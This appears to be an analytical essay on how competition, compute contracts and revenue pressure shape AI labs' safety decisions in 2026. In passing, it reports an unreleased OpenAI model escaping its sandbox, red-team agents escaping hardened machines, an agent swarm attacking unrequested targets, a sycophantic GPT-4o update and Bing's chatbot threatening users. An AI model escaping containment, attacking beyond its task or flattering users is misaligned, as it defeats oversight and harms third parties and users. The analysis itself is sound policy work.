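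In the model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint value would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Removing only the contest between labs would cut it to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction from 75% to 6%. But if labs first had to count all the danger they create, removing the contest would provide only the last 39% of that reduction. These two shares average 65%, and the average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

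Paying for more safety work helps less than one might hope. If every lab raised safety from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75% to 54%, and the labs would use some of the added safety to go faster. Under a common rule, the same safety share gives 4%. This is why Gan expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by six AI and chip companies in September 2026 that covers safety audits but not the pace of development. One lab that slowed down alone would achieve 27% of the risk reduction from a common rule. (Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), deals with how labs divide compute between customers and research.)

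### Would cheaper compute make labs safer?

Part of what AI developers pay for compute goes to chipmakers as economic rent, so it matters whether developers would be more careful if compute cost less. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer is more likely to win a fixed prize if it performs better relative to its rivals. A disaster caused by any developer eliminates the prize and imposes a further loss on everyone.

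Performance is p = B·Xₚ^β and safety is s = A·Xₛ^α / p^θ, where the letters have new meanings. *Xₚ* and *Xₛ* are the compute used for performance and for safety, and *B* and *A* are constants for how productive that compute is. *β* and *α* measure how well performance and safety scale with compute. *θ* measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. Safety *s* is given as odds, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance that the developer causes no disaster.

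If a developer doubles both uses of compute, *s* changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), so safety improves with scale only if *α* is larger than *θβ*. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, more expensive compute raises safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and lowers it if *θ* is smaller. In the first case, systems get harder to secure faster than safety work scales, so safety improves when every developer buys less compute.

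If two labs each start with *s* = 9, the chance of a disaster is 19%. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the price of compute doubles, and each lab halves the compute it devotes to each use, the effect depends on *θ*. When *θ* is 1.5, *s* rises to 10.7 and the chance of disaster falls to 16%. When *θ* is 0.5, *s* falls to 7.6 and the chance rises to 22%. In practice the labs would also shift compute between the two uses. If they make their best choices, and a disaster causes each lab a loss equal to half the value of the prize, the chance is 18% when *θ* is 1.5 and 21% when it is 0.5. Doubling the price therefore changes the risk by only one or two percentage points in this example, and the direction depends on *θ*, which nobody knows well.

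A large enough compute discount for only one lab puts it so far ahead that it can stop worrying about rivals and spend heavily on safety, which can bring the risk close to zero. A small discount can increase the risk. Even helping a lab that is somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes the outcome less safe, because the rivals cut back on safety to keep up. A cloud company that offers one lab favourable terms may therefore raise or lower the overall risk, whatever it intends.

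These results come from solving the model at many chosen points, so they are not proofs. The prize in the model is also fixed, whereas cheaper compute would probably enlarge the real market. During a chip shortage, a chipmaker that cut its prices would leave buyers with more money but roughly the same compute, so the effect that Jensen and colleagues describe would be weak until supply grew.

In Tsoy's model, a higher cost of running the AI makes businesses sell less, which gives them less reason to prevent ordinary accidents. More expensive compute therefore lowers safety or leaves it unchanged. If chipmakers' margins fell and customers paid less as a result, product safety would probably improve, but the effect on the race could go either way.

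### Why both kinds of model can be right

The travel agencies compete for customers who suffer from a bad chatbot and can switch to another agency. The labs are racing for leadership, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought anything from them. One company can face both situations at once, the first when it sells a reliable model to a bank and the second when it decides how much to spend on studying whether future models might hide their aims.

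*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) similarly argues that market forces add to the pressure of liability when accidents are small or involve the product's own users. They discipline firms much less over catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where firms may also be unable to pay for the damage. Research on preventing such catastrophes has large upfront costs and also benefits competitors, so each company has reason to let another pay. Companies also share the industry's reputation, so an AI accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would hurt careful labs along with the careless one.

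Trout proposes making major developers insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised insurer that they jointly own. The insurer could also fund research and monitor its members. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the proposal, but his account of companies' incentives doesn't depend on whether insurance is the right solution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

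Customers' ability to judge safety probably matters more than the number of competitors. If customers could not tell a safe chatbot from an unsafe one, the provider in Tsoy's model could not charge extra for safety and would have no reason to supply it. A trustworthy public test for hidden aims in AI models would turn some long-horizon safety research into product safety work, but it would not make customers pay to prevent harm to strangers.

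### What data could test the models?

The customer models assume that buyers reward safety. Researchers could test this using contract prices and renewal rates, especially by comparing customers who had experienced an AI failure with similar customers who had not. If a provider earned no higher fee for a safer model and kept no more customers, that would be strong evidence against Tsoy's mechanism.

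The race models depend most on how much a head start is worth. Researchers could test this by tracking revenue after rival launches to see whether a lab that releases a comparable model a month later wins its customers back. If it usually does, the competition to be first is weaker than Gan supposes, at least for ordinary sales. The test would provide less evidence about an irreversible lead in AI, which is the prize that worries people most.

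Labs could help to estimate *θ* by publishing how much compute it takes to hold a given failure rate constant from one generation of models to the next. The jump in short-term compute prices in 2026 also offers a natural experiment. If labs disclosed how they divide their compute, researchers could compare labs that had to buy at those prices with labs that had long contracts or their own chips, to see which reduced the share going to long-horizon safety research.

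The results are sensitive to the chance of catastrophe, which is much harder to estimate. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, the labs in Gan's model put more than half of their compute into capability research even with no prize for arriving first.

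## Can a lab with huge compute bills afford to slow down?

Labs arrange much of their compute years in advance, often through take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the service. A supplier that borrows to buy chips and build a data centre wants this guarantee first. For the lab, the contract works much like a debt, because the payments stay the same when sales fall. A lab that slows down for safety therefore still has to pay most of its bills.

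### What Anthropic has promised to pay

In the November 10 version of its share prospectus, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Committed payments | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $17.7 billion |
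| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $29.3 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $7.5 billion |

Compute bills average $26.6 billion a quarter over the 17 quarters to the end of 2030, compared with revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. They stay close to that revenue for the first year and then jump, partly because some of the facilities are not yet running.

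Anthropic would need about $50 billion of revenue a quarter, three times what it has now, to pay the later compute bills while still spending 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would reach that level in nine months. At 10% a quarter, it would take almost three years.

Some of the commitments are less firm than others. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, such as securing finance or a site, or belongs to agreements with termination rights. Such agreements account for only $4.3 billion of the first year's payments, so they give Anthropic little flexibility in the near term. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under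 agreements with no fixed value.

The terms vary by supplier. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion, and with a few contractual exceptions it must pay both even if it doesn't use the computing capacity. Its agreement with Elon Musk's SpaceX is much easier to leave. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the agreement, as signed in May 2026, costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, but that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX's own filing, quoted in Willison (2026), gives the same terms. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay about $3.75 billion over the notice period. Because SpaceX can also end the agreement, the clause gives Anthropic flexibility but makes its supply less certain.

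### How long would the money last?

Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October and raised roughly $80 billion more in its stock market listing. Together, these sums are three times the first year's committed payments. The company could make that year's payments without selling anything, though it would also have to pay its staff.

Suppose instead that revenue stopped growing and stayed at $17 billion a quarter. Apart from compute and non-cash charges, Anthropic's operating costs were about $4.5 billion in the third quarter. If those stayed flat too, and Anthropic bought no compute beyond its commitments, it would use up about $21 billion in the first year. After that it would lose almost $17 billion a quarter, and the money would run out around the middle of 2030. This estimate is crude, and investors would presumably react long before then. But it suggests that Anthropic could survive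 a pause of a few months, and that its contracts would endanger it only if growth stopped for much longer.

Chief executive Dario Amodei appears to have planned for this. EconoTimes reports that at a conference in December 2025 he said Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little compute and would be unable to pay if it ordered too much. He said the company plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. This account fits with the $5.0 billion of compute that Anthropic had to buy at short notice in the third quarter, since it would have needed to buy less that way if it had planned for rapid growth.

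### Delaying a release

A lab can pause by putting off training a new model, by finishing the model but not selling it, or by restricting what its own staff do with it. These options have very different financial effects.

Holding back a finished model costs the most in sales. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so most of its revenue probably comes from new models. Suppose models less than six months old bring in 80% of its revenue, and Anthropic releases nothing for six months.

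Slowing down would not necessarily eliminate that 80% of revenue, because the existing models would stay on sale. Customers who chose a model because it was better than its predecessor would have no reason to leave until a rival offered a better one. The table shows a range of outcomes, assuming that revenue would otherwise have grown by 20% a quarter. The growth rate and the shares of customers who leave are illustrative.

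| What happens during the six months | Revenue | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| No delay, growth continues | $44.9 billion | – |
| Customers stay, but growth stops | $34.0 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Growth stops, and a quarter of the revenue from new models gradually leaves | $30.6 billion | $14.3 billion |
| Growth stops, and all the revenue from new models gradually leaves | $20.4 billion | $24.5 billion |

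Even the worst case costs about an eighth of the cash on hand. The larger worry is whether Anthropic could pay its bills afterwards. In the last row, it ends the six months with revenue of $3.4 billion a quarter, while its committed bills average $29.3 billion a quarter from October 2027. The delay would be an expensive but bearable safety measure if customers came back when the next model appeared, but otherwise the company would be in serious trouble.

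Take-or-pay contracts make each lost customer more costly, because the lab must pay for the compute even if it doesn't use it. A lab that rented compute only as needed would save about 58 cents on compute for each dollar of sales it lost, so it would be 42 cents worse off, while a lab with fixed payments would lose the whole dollar. Anthropic isn't yet fully in that position, because about half of its third-quarter compute spending went to the short-notice purchases, which it could stop renewing if demand fell. As the long contracts start, it will have fewer such purchases to cut.

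### Delaying training

A training pause has the opposite effect at first. Anthropic pays for the chips either way, and it can use the ones freed from training to serve customers, which is especially valuable during a shortage. For example, if pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, took 20% of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter, a six-week pause would free about $900 million worth of compute. Anthropic could then replace some of its overpriced short-term purchases or accept customers it would otherwise turn away.

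The saving would be smaller if demand were weak, and some of the freed chips may go to other research. The pause would also cost money later by delaying the next model. If that model raised sales by 10%, as in the earlier illustration, releasing it six weeks late would cost Anthropic about $800 million, slightly less than the value of the freed compute. Both figures are too rough to establish which is larger, but compute contracts are clearly a much weaker argument against pausing training than against holding back a finished product.

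### What happened when OpenAI stopped

OpenAI halted some of its most important training in 2026, even though its finances were weaker than those of the other independent lab. According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause covered only part of the company's training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

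In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and announced on October 23 that it had resumed (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). If the pause began soon after the incident, it lasted between 3 and 7.5 weeks.

OpenAI did security work during the halt. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline environment for training and evaluating models, then used its strongest models to attack the barriers around it. The attacking agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Reuters reports that OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in widely used software. These tests used a great deal of compute, so part of the cost of the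 halt went to security work that the company arguably needed anyway.

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, which included the August pause and the September incident. This suggests that stopping training does little immediate harm to sales. It doesn't rule out later harm, because any loss of customers would come when a delayed model reached the market.

The OpenAI case also suggests that a lab that skips precautions to save six weeks may lose those weeks anyway when something goes wrong. Hausman gives a similar explanation for nuclear plants, whose owners invested in safety because failures shut down a profitable reactor. But OpenAI stopped after visible incidents, so its decision is little evidence of whether a lab would stop because of a risk that had not yet caused any.

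### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that would let a thief run it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

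*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) distinguishes the training delay from several other measures the company took. The company had paused general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improved, and had limited internal use of one model pending more tests. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security work. Existing models stayed on sale throughout.

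Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's training delay. The company's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the company had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where it also warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and affect revenue. The rise is therefore weak evidence about the delay itself, but investors paid $83 a share knowing about it.

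Shareholders who object to a longer pause will have limited power to prevent it. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally chooses a majority of the board. Suppliers are in a stronger position than these shareholders in one respect, because they can sue over an unpaid bill.

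It is less clear whether the delay achieves much. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

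The estimate is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep developing better methods on smaller models during the delay, and the big run will use those methods when it starts. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that this work will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The two claims don't directly contradict each other, since one is about the next model and the other is about when dangerous capabilities arrive, perhaps several models later.

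Some readers suspect that the delay is not a real sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have moved the compute to later stages of training anyway. Another replies that someone would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic has now begun to admit embedded outside evaluators, who could settle the question if they can see how the company uses its chips.

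### Why Anthropic won't promise to stop alone

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to hold back models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, though it can still choose to pause, as it did in November.

Anthropic's present position is that labs should slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

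He proposes three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that includes China. Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. He argues that the second needs government support because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Coordination would let labs do safety work without losing their commercial advantage or the American lead.

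RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives a numerical argument against a lab stopping alone. If Anthropic believes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does, then stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The argument is valid on those numbers, but they are his guesses, not Anthropic's. It also assumes that a lab must either race or leave the field, although a lab that slowed by two months might keep most of its influence. And any lab can use the same argument to keep racing by telling itself that it is the careful one.

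Amodei argues that a leading lab can also encourage its rivals to behave more safely. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but doubts that it justifies staying in front. He argues that Anthropic draws other labs into a race on capabilities as well as safety, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

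Lifland disagrees with the whole approach. He thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first.

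### Bills or rivals?

Some pacing proposals would slow research without stopping sales, so they offer a way to tell how much the compute contracts matter. Amodei wants a law requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. During the wait, a lab could still sell the model once it was safe to release, and could use its chips to serve customers.

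| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027, for every improvement | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are median estimates from the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland describes as highly uncertain. The 14-day wait has a considerably larger effect than the six-week training delay if the lab keeps to it for long enough, because it slows the process by which each model helps build the next. Lifland would go further and cap the compute that labs use for AI research, which would free still more chips for customers.

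Anthropic has committed to a waiting period of 14 days, while recommending one at least four times as long for everyone. The obvious explanation is that if it waited longer alone, rivals without the restriction would build better models sooner. Mowshowitz finds the same fear in the prospectus, where Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own AI development. If compute bills were the main reason for its caution about pausing, Anthropic should be fairly willing to adopt a long waiting period alone, because it would keep the same contracts and, for a while, have more capacity to sell.

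Competition probably explains most of Anthropic's reluctance to slow down in late 2026. Even without its compute contracts, the company would risk losing customers and influence over the technology if it slowed down. If it had no rivals, most customers would have nowhere else to go, and its cash would cover several years of slow growth. Anthropic also dropped its pause commitments three months before the SpaceX contract, so the cost of that particular contract can't explain the change. One reason for doubt is that a chief executive who is selling shares has good reason to talk about competitors and China rather than say he needs the money.

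Compute bills could matter much more from October 2027, when Anthropic's average committed payment rises by about two-thirds. The company will still be able to choose whether to slow down if its growth has been strong. If growth has been weak, even a temporary loss of customers will threaten its survival because it will still owe the committed payments, and it will find a rival's new model much harder to ignore. OpenAI may already be closer to that position because it relies on investors to cover its losses.

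An industry-wide pause would remove most of the fear of rivals, but labs would still have to pay their compute bills. A lab with Anthropic's reserves could afford six weeks without new models, but not the years of slowdown that Lifland wants, unless existing models earned far more than they do now or the suppliers agreed to change the contracts.

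## Has the need for revenue changed what labs release?

Large compute bills give a lab a reason to sell more, and critics think this has already made some AI products less safe. Most of their evidence comes from OpenAI, which has over a billion weekly users. In at least one release, OpenAI gave signs of commercial success more weight than its staff's doubts. Whether a shortage of money was the reason is much less clear, because very profitable companies have released products with similar faults.

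### What critics need to show

Critics argue that a company that needs revenue sets targets for how often people use its product. They say its engineers then train and choose models that increase use, its managers cut short or overrule tests that would delay a launch, and the product harms some of its users. Gizmodo reports that some experts go further and call flattery a deliberate way to get people hooked on talking to a chatbot.

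| Step | What would show it | Evidence so far, mainly from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Need for revenue leads to usage targets | Memos or testimony tying a target to money or rivals | Fairly strong: a 2025 memo set a goal for daily users during a competitive alarm |
| Usage targets shape training | Records of why engineers chose each training signal | Partial: OpenAI gave users' approval too much weight, but perhaps by mistake |
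| Usage figures decide launches | Records of who objected and why they lost | Strong for one update |
| Hurry reduces testing | Testing time and missed faults for many releases | Thin |
| The release harms users | Health of similar users given different versions | Individual cases and correlations |

### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

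OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers similar to the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

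A small change in how much users' ratings count can switch training from favouring honesty to favouring flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up a fraction *w* of the total score, the flattering answer scores higher when 0.5*w* > 0.3(1 − *w*), or *w* > 0.375. With these invented numbers, training favours honesty when ratings count for 35% of the score and flattery when they count for 40%.

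OpenAI's standard tests before launch looked good, as did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery. The company released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to this version. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought the model was too eager to keep conversations going, but lost the argument.

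Usage figures therefore influenced this launch, but the connection to OpenAI's losses is weaker. People also return to a product because it is useful, and even a company with plenty of money would want to know whether they return. OpenAI's quick withdrawal counts against the charge that it wanted the flattery.

OpenAI's next steps look worse for the company. It went back to a version from March to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, even though chief executive Sam Altman also considered it too flattering. OpenAI had taken days to remove the version that embarrassed it in public, but it took more than three months to replace the milder March version with GPT-5, which was less flattering and became the default in August.

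### Harm that small tests miss

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The best-known death is that of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked with the chatbot about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI. Raine died two weeks before the April 25 update, so it played no part. A lawyer quoted by PolitiFact blames GPT-4o's overall design, which he thinks OpenAI aimed at "becoming everybody's best friend".

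It's hard to tell from individual cases how often the chatbot causes a crisis. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% express suicidal intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of them would presumably have had these problems without a chatbot.

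OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. If heavy use causes the harm, optimising for usage is dangerous. But the link may instead arise because people who are already lonely use the chatbot more.

A randomised comparison of two versions could settle this, and OpenAI already randomises users in its A/B tests, but rare harms need a much larger test than common behaviours do. Detecting a 20% rise in signs of psychosis from a base of 0.07% would take roughly 600,000 users in each group, while detecting a rise from 50% to 52% in the share who return the next day would take about 10,000. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A company that relies on small tests will therefore see the commercial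 benefit of a change and miss a rare harm, even if its managers care about both.

### Have labs cut testing short?

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its checks faster. METR, an outside evaluator, also wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time.

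Safety documents sometimes came late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a major model. OpenAI said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI, which was losing money, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

Google did much the same with far more money. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. Its parent, Alphabet, had made a net profit of $100 billion the year before and could easily have paid to have the card ready on time. Microsoft was also very profitable in 2023, when it added a chatbot to Bing that threatened people and told a columnist that it loved him. Fear of falling behind a rival seems to explain these cases better than lack of cash, and it probably explains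 part of OpenAI's hurry too.

The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2026 concerned severe risks such as cyberattacks, so we can't infer from them whether consumer products now get more careful testing.

Better evidence would show, for each release, when evaluators received the final version, what they missed and whether anyone objected. Testing time alone can mislead, since an automated test may do in a day what used to take weeks. More time might have made little difference to the GPT-4o update, because testers had already noticed that something was wrong but had no power to stop the launch. OpenAI has since promised to let problems such as deception or hallucination block a release even when A/B test results look good.

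### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, ten months after the flattering update, so ads can't explain that update. The concern is how ads will affect later models.

*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out OpenAI's limits on ads in advance. Under these limits, ads appear only on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. They are labelled and separate from answers, which they do not influence. Advertisers can't read conversations, users can turn off personalisation, and OpenAI does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". During the first test, OpenAI also showed no ads to users it believed to be under 18 or in conversations near topics such as health, mental health and politics.

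OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still select models by whether people return every day, the measure that favoured the April 2025 update.

The separation between ads and answers is partly technical. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes how a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and the ad system then runs an auction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) adds that the ad system runs separately from the one that writes replies. This should make it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular answer, but managers can still see which version of a model earns more from ads when they choose which to release next.

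Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked for two years on OpenAI's safety policies and how it built and priced models, resigned in February over ads in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she accepts that models are expensive to run and that ads bring in revenue. But people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she thinks using this archive for advertising creates a serious risk of manipulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* presents her objection as mainly about trust. Gizmodo likewise notes that OpenAI's statement about engagement is not binding.

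In March, OpenAI (2026) reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed the ads. These results are mildly reassuring, but they don't fully answer Hitzig's concern, because people may keep trusting a chatbot that has started to manipulate them.

The business then grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised ad revenue at $1 billion at the end of August. By October there were more than 100,000 advertisers, five times as many as in late August, and ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Annualised revenue reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the $3 billion figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

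Even at $3 billion a year, ads would bring in $750 million a quarter, about 7% of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter, before the costs of running the ad business. Ad revenue would be roughly $3 a year per weekly user, compared with $96 from a Go subscriber. Ads do little to relieve the financial pressure now, but the low revenue per user gives OpenAI a strong reason to expand them.

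That reason is getting stronger. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total revenue had not grown in two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

How ads affect safety will depend on what advertisers pay for. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of conversation uses compute and brings in no revenue, so OpenAI mainly wants people to renew. Ads make some extra conversations profitable. But in most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases, and if the limit on sensitive topics still holds, a three-hour conversation about loneliness earns nothing while a short question about running shoes may earn something. OpenAI is therefore less likely to encourage emotional dependence than a social network that sells ads by the view. It has a more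 obvious incentive to bias shopping advice, particularly since it plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users.

Outsiders could check for bias by asking the same questions from free and paid accounts and counting how often the answers favour advertised products. They could miss a model that OpenAI had trained to be more habit-forming, because both kinds of account might use it. They would need the company's records of how it chose between versions to detect that.

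### Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to artificial characters, often as companions. Investors put in $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Several families had sued, claiming their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports.

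A shortage of money is a poor explanation for Character.AI's failures on child safety, because the first death that led to a lawsuit happened in February 2024, less than a year after the company's funding round. The risk came from the product itself, since a companion app does well when people become attached to it. A rich company can make the same mistake. Meta had internal rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and removed them after Reuters asked about them in 2025. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, when it was already in legal trouble, which suggests that lawsuits and regulators can make even a weak company give up users.

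The harm contributed to the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company blames high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". But Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that, by the company's account, the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. The company had made the product worse to save money, but that had not worked.

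Weak finances more clearly affect what happens after the harm. In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. The company has debts above $50 million and lists more than 200 creditors, so people with unpaid claims may not recover all they are owed, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

Bankruptcy also made users' private conversations an asset that could be sold. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected. The company says user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

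### Does safety sell?

The opposing argument is that unsafe products are bad for business. A company that lets an AI agent handle its payments will pay more for an agent that makes fewer mistakes, as in Tsoy's model. Anthropic's share prospectus presents safety as a commercial advantage, though Mowshowitz notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a prosaic problem. One would expect this of a sales document, because reliability is the part of safety that customers pay for.

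Anthropic had built a test for flattery by 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, three years before OpenAI added one to its launch process. Anthropic was then young and had very little revenue, so a lab can do this kind of work without much money. But it also had few customers to please, which suggests the founders' priorities mattered more than sales.

There is little evidence that incidents reduce a lab's sales much. OpenAI's revenue grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026 despite its security incidents. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites Bloomberg's explanation that new models, aggressive price cuts and a push into AI agents restored its momentum. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI might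 have grown faster without the incidents, but buyers seem to react more to quality and price than to incidents.

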